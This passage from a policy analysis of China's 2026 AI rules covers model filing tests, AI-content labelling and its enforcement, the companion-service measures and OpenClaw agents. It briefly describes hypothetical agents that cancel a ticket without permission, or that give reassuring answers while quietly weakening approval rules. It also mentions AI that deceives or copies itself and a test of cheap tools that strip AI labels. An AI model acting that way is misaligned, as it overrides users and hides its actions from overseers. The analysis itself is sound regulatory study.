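| Users who keep entering unlawful material | Measures such as suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets and announces its own limit |
| Moderation staff | Enough for the scale of the service | Same, and assessors interview them |
| Third-party models | The provider must use a filed model | No equivalent clause |
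| Models that run on a device | No specific rules | Separate rules on updates, content checks and logs |

The scoring barely changed, but the new standard explains in much more detail how assessors should check compliance. For each requirement, it sets out which documents to inspect or tests to run, the expected result and how to reach a verdict. For example, an assessor may look for records showing that the company improved its output after monitoring it. The 95% and 5% refusal rates now appear only in a reference appendix, while the 90% pass rate remains in the main text. This move to the appendix probably matters little for a filing, because the whole standard is formally voluntary and regulators use it anyway.

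The loss of the clause on third-party models also matters less than it might seem, because the CAC's registration procedure covers only apps that call a filed model. A more interesting omission is a passage in which TC260 had told providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, though it included no test for these risks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that China's current rules mainly target harm from content and security failures rather than catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities.

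Both versions are more specific than the Measures about user notices. A service with a screen interface must disclose its limitations, a summary of the models and algorithms it uses, and the personal information it collects. The information must be easy to find, for example on the home page and in the service agreement. The airline would have to make its chatbot's limitations easy for the traveller to find, but it wouldn't have to repeat them when the chatbot told her about refunds. If a provider trains on what users type, it must let them opt out, and any opt-out menu should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

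The moderation staff are the nearest thing to continuing human oversight. Their duties include following national policy, analysing complaints from third parties and improving the service in response. The standard sets no ratio of staff to users and doesn't require staff to watch live conversations. People also grade the test sample and review every item of training data labelled for safety. This work may improve later answers, but it doesn't give the traveller someone who can step in during her conversation.

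### Services that run on the phone

On 15 July 2026 the CAC published its first filings for models tailored to smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Merits & Tree lists the seven services:

- Apple Intelligence
- Huawei's Xiaoyi AI
- OPPO's Andes GPT
- vivo's on-device BlueLM model
- Xiaomi's HyperAI
- Samsung's Galaxy AI
- Nubia's Doubao phone model

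Three more phone services had completed filing by the end of October.

A filing covers a model and the stated setting in which it will be used. Apple's Shanghai company obtained approval on 8 July for use on iPhones, according to Deep News' *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait*. *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the business news site Yicai, links to the site's 9 November report that Apple had completed a filing for two more settings, tablets and laptops.

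A model on a phone complicates record-keeping, because the phone can process a request without sending it to the provider. GB/T 45654-2025 therefore requires a security module on the device that checks generated content against keyword lists and keeps safety logs. The device must be able to upload the logs when it is online or let someone export them locally. With local export, the only copy may be on the user's phone, which is good for her privacy but leaves the provider without a record if she loses the phone. The standard doesn't specify what the logs should contain or how long the device should keep them.

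The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the provider must send security updates whenever the phone is connected. If a user goes a long time without installing a major model update, the provider must remind them repeatedly. This is one of the few warnings the standard requires providers to give users at a particular time, although it concerns outdated software rather than a doubtful answer.

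### Testing answers and testing actions

In the filing test, assessors score what a model writes. An agent also calls tools, meaning it sends instructions to other software, such as a booking system. Suppose a traveller asks whether she can get her money back, and the agent replies politely with the correct policy while cancelling her ticket. An assessor who sees only the reply would find none of the test's 31 risks in it. The test does not require the assessor to connect the model to a booking system and check whether the ticket was cancelled.

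*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's good answers are poor evidence that its actions are safe. A model can write a reassuring message while weakening an approval rule or changing who has access to a file, and it can write something alarming without changing anything. The paper's test puts an agent in a simulated office, records every file before and after each instruction, and scores the files rather than the conversation. The paper adds that a model's risks depend on the software around it, which determines its tools, its permissions and which of its actions are logged. Two airlines could build agents on the same filed model, and only one of the agents might ask before cancelling.

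GB/T 45654-2025 touches on actions in a few places. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. These attacks are a serious danger for agents. A service used for "automatic control" or in other important settings needs protection that matches the risk, though a booking agent probably isn't automatic control in this sense. The assessor checks whether the technical plan includes this protection, but doesn't have to test the system's behaviour.

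An assessor could also interpret the risk list broadly enough to cover tool calls. A tool call is usually text that the model generates, and the list includes infringement of "other legitimate rights and interests", which might cover cancelling a ticket without permission. A provider could therefore add test questions designed to elicit harmful commands and count those commands as bad answers. The standard allows this but does not require it for filing.

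In fairness to the current system, an agent built on a filed model already has some safeguards. The model has been tested for unlawful content and shown to refuse many dangerous requests, which should make the agent harder to use for fraud or harassment. The agent's provider must also show which model it uses, accept complaints, and keep records when it discovers illegal use. The CAC's campaign against unregistered and otherwise non-compliant products has already extended to agents.

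These inherited checks help most when the user asks for something harmful. The traveller asked an innocent question, but her agent acted without permission. To prevent that, someone has to examine the agent's permissions and confirmation steps, which are part of the airline's software and may not have existed when the developer filed the model.

If an airline later gives a registered chatbot the power to cancel tickets, the model stays the same, so the duty to reassess after an important model update doesn't clearly apply. The 2018 rules require a new assessment for some added functions, but only those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

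## Labels and records for AI-generated content

Labelling applies to what a model produces, unlike filing, which deals with the model before the public uses it. Labels have to work even after a picture or clip has left the provider's app. The rules have two parts, both in force since 1 September 2025. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which the CAC issued with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator, set out who must label what. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the wording, size and data format.

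The CAC calls the labelling Measures a "normative document", a lower grade than the departmental measures many accounts class them as. A normative document fills in the details of existing rules, in this case the 2022 algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the 2023 generative AI measures. The labelling Measures set no penalties of their own, and Article 13 leaves punishment to other laws and regulations.

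### Labels people can see or hear

Providers must explicitly label content if their service could confuse or mislead the public. This test comes from the deep synthesis provisions. The standard's examples include chatbots, writing tools, cloned voices, face swaps, and image, music and video generators, so few consumer services are exempt. A written or spoken label must mention both AI and the fact that it generated or synthesised the content, except that a small "AI" mark is enough for text.

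| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or an "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Clearly legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Speech, or a short-long, short-short rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Speech at normal speed |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
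| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interactive screen | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Always visible |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI", which few callers to an airline's voice assistant would recognise. On a video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the label's text must be at least 54 pixels tall. But a two-second label is brief, and trimming the opening of the clip may remove it.

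If a provider lets users download, copy or export content, the file must also contain an explicit label. For the traveller asking about a refund, a permanent line at the bottom of the chat window would be enough. She would know that software had written the answer, but the label doesn't have to include a warning that the answer might be wrong.

### The record inside the file

The implicit label is a short piece of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture or sound. Suppose someone uses PaperCrane, an invented video app, to generate a clip of a flooded airport. The app would write a record like this into the file:

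```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "PaperCrane",
  "ProduceID": "PC-8841207",
  "ReservedCode1": "",
  "ContentPropagator": "PaperCrane",
  "PropagateID": "PC-8841207",
  "ReservedCode2": ""
}}
```

PaperCrane appears twice because the standard requires the generating service to enter itself as the first distributor. The user then uploads the clip to RiverVideo, a platform that is also fictional. RiverVideo reads the record, publishes the clip with a notice beside it, and enters its own name and number.

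| Field | What it holds | When the clip leaves PaperCrane | After RiverVideo publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Status: 1 for confirmed AI content, 2 for possible, 3 for suspected | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service | PaperCrane | PaperCrane |
| ProduceID | The producer's unique number for the content | PC-8841207 | PC-8841207 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the producer | Empty | Empty |
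| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distributor | PaperCrane | RiverVideo |
| PropagateID | The distributor's unique number for the content | PC-8841207 | RV-550917 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the distributor | Empty | Empty |

A file may contain only one such record, with room for one distributor. If somebody downloads the clip and posts it on a second platform, that platform would presumably replace RiverVideo's name with its own. The record would then show where the clip began and where it was last posted, but not where it was posted in between.

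An investigator who finds the clip can give PaperCrane its number and ask who made it. The record has no field for the user, the prompt, the model or the time, so the answer depends on PaperCrane's logs. However, *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents, lists a generation timestamp among the standard's requirements.

The number also means little outside the company that issued it. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, notes in *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* that there is no globally recognised numbering system for individual pieces of content. Meta, Apple and Google mark AI images with a different IPTC field, which a Chinese platform would miss if it searched only for the "AIGC" record.

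TC260 has tried to make image records easier to read across services. Its practice guide explains how to embed the same fields in JPEG, PNG and other common formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*. Ordinary chatbot text is harder to mark because words copied from a chat window have no file to carry the record. The CAC decided not to require hidden marks in the text itself, citing technical difficulty and cost.

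### How platforms sort content

Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata of what users upload. Article 6 sets out three categories, which match the three values of the Label field.

| Category | What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Metadata that clearly identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| Possible | No implicit label, but the user declares that AI made the content | The content may be AI-generated |
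| Suspected | No implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

In each case the platform must place a prominent notice near the content and add its own name and a content number to the metadata. A machine-readable record of AI generation is enough for a video to be labeled "confirmed", but a user's declaration leads only to a "possible" label, even when the declaration is true.

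Platforms must also provide a labelling tool and remind users to declare AI content, which Article 10 requires users to do. If the user doesn't declare it, the metadata is empty, and the platform detects no traces of AI generation, the video appears without a label. Article 6 sets no minimum standard for detection, so a platform with a weak detector will have fewer suspected videos to label.

For possible and suspected content, the platform may not know which service generated the file. Its new record then leads back to the platform and, through the platform's logs, to the account that uploaded the file. This can help an investigator find the person who posted a fake, but not identify the service that generated it.

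### When a user can get an unlabelled copy

Article 9 allows a provider to supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it, as a film studio might for shots it is editing. The user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. The provider must also keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

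This exception covers only the explicit label. Article 5 separately requires an implicit label, so PaperCrane would still have to write its record into the file. A user who later publishes the clip must declare that AI made it and add an explicit label.

The log requirement is more specific than the general one in the Cybersecurity Law because it covers the recipient's identity, but it doesn't expressly cover the content number. If PaperCrane recorded only that a customer had received unlabelled videos in November, it might be unable to tell which customer had made the airport clip. A company that wanted a useful log would store the content number with the account and the time of export. It could still delete the entry after six months, even if the clip started circulating later.

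陈兵 and 张虹 (2026), in *构建全链条闭环体系，有效治理虚拟“伪专家”乱象*, describe vendors of digital presenters that advertise "label-free export" as a core feature. 中国青年报's *“虚拟专家”批量上线，谁在隐藏AI标识* (2026) shows a platform with an option to "hide AI label" when exporting a video. The article also describes a buyer who ordered protein powder after a supposed university expert recommended it in a video, and received a very poor product.

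An export button like this is legal only if the provider has the required agreement and log, which a viewer can't see. A seller who then posts the fake expert without a label breaks Article 10 even if the provider followed the rules.

### Enforcement in 2026

The clearest labelling case involved three ByteDance services: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the content-generation website Jimeng AI. On 28 April 2026, Reuters reported that they had failed to carry out the labelling rules effectively. The authorities summoned the companies' representatives, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. The CAC gave no details of the penalties, so it's unclear whether anyone paid a fine. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) adds that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 generative AI measures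 as well as the labelling rules.

Two days later the CAC announced its four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Poor labelling was one of four targets in the first phase, and the large totals in the CAC's statement of 6 July combine all four. Regulators took down products, posts and accounts, as well as more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets.

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Reported action | Share that concerns labelling |
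|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI content without labels | 13,421 accounts penalised; over 543,000 items removed | The main subject, though the cases also included invented stories and impersonation |
| 28 April | Three ByteDance services | Corrections, warnings and unspecified penalties | All of it |
| May | Misleading short videos, including staged ones | Over 520,000 videos removed and 68,000 accounts punished since January | Unknown |
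| 6 July | First phase of the AI campaign | Over 14,000 products dealt with, 6 million items removed and 26,000 accounts penalised | Unknown; one of four targets |
| 2 September | Second phase of the AI campaign | Over 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalised and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with | Unknown; mainly harmful content |

The February figures in TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) are therefore the best available count of labelling enforcement, but they are imperfect because they would include an account that posted a fabricated disaster without a label even if regulators cared mostly about the fabrication.

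The September total for removed items is lower than July's, so the two phases must have separate counts. Together they come to more than 11.6 million items. The number of products dealt with has grown since the 2025 campaign, which had dealt with just over 3,500 by June of that year, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). That campaign took place before the labelling rules were in force, so the increase doesn't show that compliance with them has worsened.

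The CAC's September statement from the second phase gives examples of accounts that used AI to fake disaster scenes, impersonate celebrities or distort classic novels. It also describes agents, found on several sites, with cover images, profiles and conversations that contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. Operators that refused to fix such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Regulators treated these agents as a source of harmful content, and the statement does not mention any actions the agents took in other companies' systems.

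The CAC reported some changes in how companies label content, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the providers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had stepped up their compliance with the labelling rules. Neither account gives a before-and-after measurement.

### How labels disappear

Metadata is easy to lose by accident. When an app re-encodes a video to make it smaller, it writes a new file and may not copy the metadata into it. A screenshot or screen recording is also a new file without the original's metadata. A visible label would remain in the picture unless someone cropped or covered it, but a clip exported under Article 9 might not have one.

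People also remove labels on purpose. 尹 (2026), in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, tested this for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily in June. The reporter generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several social platforms without declaring that AI had made them. Every platform added an AI notice within ten minutes. The reporter then ran the same pictures through removal tools, many of which cost between 1 and 10 yuan on a second-hand marketplace, and posted them again. None of the platforms added a notice, even to a picture that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" watermark. The fictitious jewellery shop soon gained followers, and one person asked how to buy the earrings.

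The tools replaced the AI-related metadata, and some also added noise to the pixels to make pictures look more like photographs. The experiment tested deliberate tampering, not ordinary re-encoding or screen capture. Experts told the newspaper that platforms' first checks mostly look for metadata, since fully analyzing every upload would be expensive and slow. Such a platform would also have trouble with an ordinary screenshot.

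Earlier results varied a lot between platforms. *AI痕迹追踪简史* (林克, 2026) describes two tests by different media outlets in autumn 2025. In the first week after the rules took effect, Kuaishou performed reasonably well, while Douyin's automatic recognition hardly worked. By late October, Douyin had the highest recognition rate for AI videos, and Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video service labelled none of the test videos that lacked a watermark. Part of the reversal may reflect which videos each outlet chose.

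A year after the rules took effect, 央视新闻 still found many unlabelled AI videos, along with labels in small, pale type that viewers could easily miss. Its reporters took several videos of supposed professionals to a state research institute, whose detection system gave one of them a 96% probability of being AI-generated.

### The regulators' answer

A watermark embedded in an image's pixels is usually more durable than metadata. According to *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (Li, 2026), regulators tend to combine the two methods. China requires metadata but only encourages watermarks. The CAC explained that it wanted a method companies could introduce cheaply, and that it considered watermarking multimedia files too difficult or too expensive to require of everyone.

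The standard's two reserved fields offer some protection. PaperCrane could put a digital signature in ReservedCode1, and the signature check would fail if someone later changed the signed data. But the fields are optional, and the standard doesn't set up a common system for verifying signatures, so RiverVideo might not be able to check PaperCrane's. A signature also doesn't help if the whole record is missing.

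Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. The sellers of the jewellery reporter's software were probably breaking this rule openly. Taking a screenshot to show a friend also removes the metadata, but it probably doesn't break the rule, because the ban requires malice.

In May 2026, after a trial on 12 platforms, the CAC ordered services to require users to label short videos before posting them, according to 中国日报网's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026). Platforms must offer six required tags, including one for AI-generated content. They must also review new and old videos, adding or correcting labels where necessary. 张晓雯 (2026), in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, writes that the major short-video platforms had applied the order by 14 June and would not distribute videos without a proper label.

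This is a sensible response to lost metadata, since an uploader can declare a screen recording as easily as an original file. It does much less against fraud, because the seller with the fake expert can choose a different tag, and the platform must then rely on its detector again.

### Why a label can't trace an action

Labels are attached to files, but when an agent pays a bill or cancels a ticket, it may change only an entry in a bank's or airline's database. If the agent produces a receipt, the app could correctly label it as AI-generated, but the label would show what produced the receipt, not who authorised the payment. Deletions are harder still to label, because the file that might have carried the label no longer exists.

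The seven fields also do not record the traveller's request, the permission her agent relied on or the airline's response. An identity code for the agent would show which system acted. The rest would still have to come from the companies' logs, which would need a shared reference to show that the agent's instruction and the airline's cancellation were part of the same event.

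## The 2026 rules on AI companions

The rules on AI companions tie warnings to what a particular user is doing, such as chatting for more than two hours or talking about suicide, whereas a label on an AI-generated video is the same for every viewer. These rules are probably China's most exact AI rules on when a provider must warn a user or step in.

The CAC published draft measures on 27 December 2025. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The table compares the draft with the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in full into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

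| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with users (Article 2) | The same, but only if the emotional interaction is sustained (Article 2) |
| Reminder that the user is talking to AI | A prominent notice, plus a pop-up at first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence (Article 16) | "Effective measures" to inform the user, plus a pop-up or similar notice on signs of excessive dependence or addiction (Article 18) |
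| Reminder after long use | After two hours, a pop-up or similar notice suggesting a pause (Article 17) | Every two hours, a chat message or pop-up about time spent (Article 18) |
| Crisis response | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | The provider takes necessary intervention measures and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13) |
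| Emergency contacts | Collected from minors and older users (Article 11) | Users of any age must give necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact (Article 12) |
| Minors | A minors' mode; a guardian's consent for emotional companionship at any age under 18 (Article 12) | A minors' mode with parental controls suited to different ages; no virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other companion services under 14 (Article 14) |
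| Thresholds for a safety assessment | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, as well as launches and major changes (Article 21) | The same (Article 22) |
| Fines | None beyond those in other laws (Article 29) | 10,000–100,000 yuan in serious cases, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers (Article 30) |

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, concludes that the final version is softer overall but stricter on child protection. That is roughly right, with exceptions. The final version drops the draft's parental consent requirement for 14- to 17-year-olds, although the ban on virtual partners and relatives now protects them. The draft also banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. Article 15 of the final version instead requires guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt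 answers to requests for help. The fines are new but small for a large company, so the power to order a service to close probably matters more.

### Which services count as companions

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final Article 2 excludes customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, treats "sustained" as the dividing line, so that the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single conversation with a customer-service bot.

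Most agents that carry out tasks are therefore exempt. An agent that writes code or fills in spreadsheets is a work assistant, and the airline's booking agent is customer service. Article 13 requires companion providers to intervene when they discover that a user faces a major loss of property, but a bank would have no such duty under these measures, even if its own agent were emptying a customer's account.

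The measures could cover an agent with a fixed personality that chats with its user every evening and also orders her groceries. Its provider would have to remind her about the time she spends using it and avoid manipulating her emotions to make her buy things (Article 8). But the measures wouldn't require the agent to ask before paying. Article 6 comes closest to addressing user authorisation, by supporting research into authorisation by electronic signature.

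The exclusions also leave a gap for people who confide in ordinary chatbots. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (People's Daily overseas edition, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 school pupils in seven provinces. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something was troubling them. The article doesn't give the number who used companion apps. A pupil who tells a homework assistant about suicidal thoughts has no clear protection under Article 13, unless regulators decide that repeated confidences make the assistant a companion.

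In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) call for a tighter definition and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also criticise the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable users, and propose considering users' mental state as well. A lonely 35-year-old can be at greater risk than a cheerful 70-year-old, but only the 70-year-old gets the extra warnings in Article 15.

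### What the reminders can achieve

The two-hour reminder applies to every user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but it is a separate requirement in the full text of the rules. Article 18 doesn't define continuous use, so it is unclear whether a five-minute break resets the two-hour count.

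The draft's pop-ups at first use and at login would have been easy to enforce, because an inspector could check for them by opening the app. The phrase "effective measures" gives providers more choice in design but leaves more room for dispute about what complies. It may also spare users a daily pop-up that they would soon dismiss without reading.

Han Kun's lawyers expect that users who clearly know they are talking to a machine will be much less likely to become dependent. They cite no evidence, and there is a well-known counterexample, though a single case doesn't settle the question. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him write it and knew without a pop-up reminder that it was a program, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, as 刘书亮 and 陈曦 recall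 in *警惕AI陪伴成为情绪刚需* (2026).

Yao Rong, an education professor interviewed by People's Daily, suspects that children gradually stop caring whether the other party is a machine, as long as it answers and comforts them. Yao thinks that a platform with pop-ups and a minors' mode hasn't necessarily done its duty, and that regulators should also look at whether the product encourages constant interaction and what the company does after it finds a risk. The measures do address product design. Article 8 prohibits excessive flattery that leads to dependence and damages real relationships, and Article 10 forbids providers to make dependence a goal of the service. These rules address the cause of the problem more directly than a timer does, but compliance is harder to check.

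A more informative notice might also help. 崔靖梓 (2026) argues in the Legal Daily article *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* that users should be told about the service's limits and important charges, and that in counselling settings they should be told clearly that it has no professional qualifications. A user who knows she is talking to software may still believe it is competent to treat depression.

### From human takeover to "necessary" intervention

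The draft set out three levels of response. If a user showed extreme emotions or addiction, the provider had to intervene suitably. If the provider detected a serious risk to the user's life, health or property, it had to send prepared replies to calm the user, encourage them to seek help and offer professional support. If the user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

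Article 13 of the final measures sets two levels of response. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider is to send calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. When a user is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens life or health, or faces or has already suffered a major loss of property, the provider must take "necessary" measures to intervene, such as offering appropriate help, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The final measures also removed human takeover from the safety assessment. The draft required providers to report on takeovers, while the final Article 23 refers to how they manage interventions.

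The draft would have required an employee to take over from the AI character when a user said they were going to kill themselves. The final measures let the software keep replying if it offers suitable help, and an automated call to a relative might satisfy the duty to contact someone.

According to AI Safety in China, the final version dropped some requirements because companies would have struggled to meet them across a large service. It gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows the difficulty. An app with 10 million monthly users might have 1,000 who are in real danger in a given month. If its detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, staff would receive about 10,900 alerts that month, of which only about one in twelve would be real.

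That is about 360 alerts a day. At half an hour each, they would fill roughly 23 eight-hour shifts, a significant but manageable expense for a company with 10 million users. An app with 100,000 users would get only three or four alerts a day, but it would still need someone on duty at all hours, which takes at least four full-time employees. On these assumptions, the takeover rule would have been hardest on small companies. A less accurate detector would make it harder on large companies too, because most of the work comes from false alarms.

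Crises are also hard to detect in companion apps. 刘书亮 and 陈曦 compare using one to writing a novel in dialogue, with the user supplying half the lines. A sentence about suicide may belong to a character in the story. If an employee intervened every time, strangers would read many intimate conversations in which no one was in danger.

The case against the change is that it removed the human employee from the situation in which software is least trustworthy. The model that has to respond to the crisis has been playing the user's partner or friend, perhaps for months, and may have misjudged her state throughout. Her emergency contact may be asleep, or may be the cause of her distress. The draft required both an employee in the conversation and a call to her contact. Because Article 13 doesn't define "necessary", a company can start with the cheapest measure and wait for a regulator to object.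 Han Kun describes the article as a minimum responsibility to identify risks and respond to them.

The draft's takeover requirement was weaker than it looks, though, because it set no deadline and didn't require the employee to have any training. The final text also improved the rule on emergency contacts. The draft required companies to collect them only from minors and older users, which would have left many adults with nobody for the company to call.

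Compared with the draft, the final measures give weaker protection to someone who openly says she is about to kill herself, and somewhat better protection to adults in other kinds of trouble. The argument from scale justifies some relief for small companies, but not dropping the largest companies' duty to have a person take over the conversation. The regulators could have exempted small services or let several companies share a trained crisis team.

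Regulators could still require human intervention without rewriting Article 13. Article 9 requires providers to have content-management staff suited to the service's type, size and users, and provincial offices review the assessments every year. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭倩, 2026) reports that Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for supporting standards when the measures took effect. Such a standard could specify when a person has to step in and how quickly.

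The rules on record-keeping are less specific than those on warnings. Article 10 requires providers to keep network logs in accordance with the law, but no article specifically requires a record of what the detector flagged, how the software replied or whom the company called. Article 24 requires records when a provider discovers that its service poses a major safety risk, but omits the draft's duty to report such discoveries to the authorities. Article 16 lets users delete their chat histories, which protects their privacy but may leave investigators without the conversation they most need after a death.

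### Why Doubao and Qwen closed their custom agents

Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew custom agent features in June and July 2026. These "agents" were mostly characters. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao and Qwen both offered agents made by the company and by users. A user could write a description to turn the general chatbot into a named tutor, assistant, role-playing character or companion with a fixed tone. These agents mainly talked, and few could have carried out a task such as cancelling a ticket.

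Doubao notified its users on Friday 3 July that the feature would close on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Qwen told its users on Saturday morning that it would close its humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. After that, users would lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations.

Doubao let users view and export their conversations for three months. According to Ma and Zhang, it would permanently delete all the related data on 15 October. Chen says only that after that date ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy, and users could no longer view or recover it in the app. Data that users can't see may therefore still exist on the company's servers, which matters if someone later complains about what a character told them.

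On the social network Weibo, some users objected that they were losing companions they had talked to for a long time. Others thought the companies were sensibly cutting costs and complying with the rules. Some parents of small children were relieved, according to Just Security, a US-based law and policy site. The site argues that governments should treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults as well.

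The timing suggests that the measures played a large part, as does Qwen's decision to close "humanlike" agents first. Regulators were also already removing such characters. On 26 June, Shanghai's cyberspace office announced that it had taken down more than 14,000 non-compliant agents, which Maynard describes as user-built companion chatbots. Ma and Zhang mention that the AI company MiniMax had removed agents that helped people bet on sports. Ten days after Shanghai's announcement, the CAC's national total for AI products of all kinds was also just over 14,000, so either Shanghai's agents made up most of it or the two offices were counting differently.

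The measures don't ban companions for adults, and they don't cover many of the tutors and assistants that disappeared along with the companions. Maynard complains that headlines conflated the rule with the removals. Smaller companion apps stayed open. When People's Daily tried EVE and MoMood, the apps asked adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number, and some platforms locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

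The commercial explanation, that the agents earned too little, is compatible with the legal one. Companionship is EVE's product, so EVE has to pay for identity checks, crisis detection and safety assessments. Custom characters were one of many features in Doubao and Qwen, and separating the companions from the tutors would also have cost money, so it was simpler to close them all. Neither company has given this as its reason.

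ByteDance was still pursuing agents that carry out tasks. In June it had launched paid Doubao plans with agent capabilities, according to Global Times, which published Ma and Zhang's report. The companion measures don't apply to those agents if they work as office assistants.

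## OpenClaw and the first official guidance on running agents

OpenClaw, the program that made agents popular in China in early 2026, acts on its user's computer, whereas the custom characters that Doubao and Qwen closed mostly talked. It lets a language model run commands, read and change files, and operate a browser. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it, according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026). It came out in November 2025, according to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from the Singaporean regulator IMDA. It is open source, so anyone can download the code, run it and change it.

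### How it works and why it spread

In a guide to such agents for China's AI Industry Alliance, Wei, Shi and colleagues divide OpenClaw into four layers: message channels, a gateway, the agent itself and its tools. Suppose the traveller installs it on her laptop and gives it her airline password. She then sends it a WeChat message from a train, asking whether she can get a refund. The gateway checks that the message comes from an authorised account and passes it on. The agent adds what it has stored from earlier conversations and sends everything to a language model, often on another company's servers. The model chooses a step, such as opening the airline's website. OpenClaw carries out that step, returns the result to the model and receives the next step. If that step is to press "cancel booking", OpenClaw can press it, unless someone has set it to require approval first.

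Chinese users nicknamed the program "lobster" after its logo and called running it "raising lobsters". Xinmin Weekly (2026) describes one of the program's best-known promoters, the entrepreneur Fu Sheng, who showed his agent to 550,000 viewers in a live broadcast. It scheduled a daily news briefing for 9 a.m., updated a website in two minutes and messaged his contacts on WeChat to announce the update. Earlier, when the site kept failing, the agent had traced the fault to a bug in the official code and reported it to OpenClaw's developers.

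OpenClaw was also easy to install. By 10 March, all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). Some people paid strangers to set it up, and Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* warned that these strangers could plant malware or steal access keys.

### An agent without a clear provider

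China's AI rules place most duties on the provider, but it is hard to say who the provider of an OpenClaw agent is. Steinberger wrote the program but doesn't run the traveller's agent. The company behind the language model is probably a provider under the 2023 generative AI measures, but it only answers the requests her agent sends and has no control over her laptop. The cloud platforms may supply only a rented computer and an installer, and outsiders write many of the plugins. The traveller doesn't offer the agent to anyone else, so she isn't a provider.

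No rule clearly requires anyone to log what an agent does on a user's own laptop, warn the user before it acts, or stop it. The six-month log duty applies to network operators, and applying it to one person with a laptop would be hard to justify.

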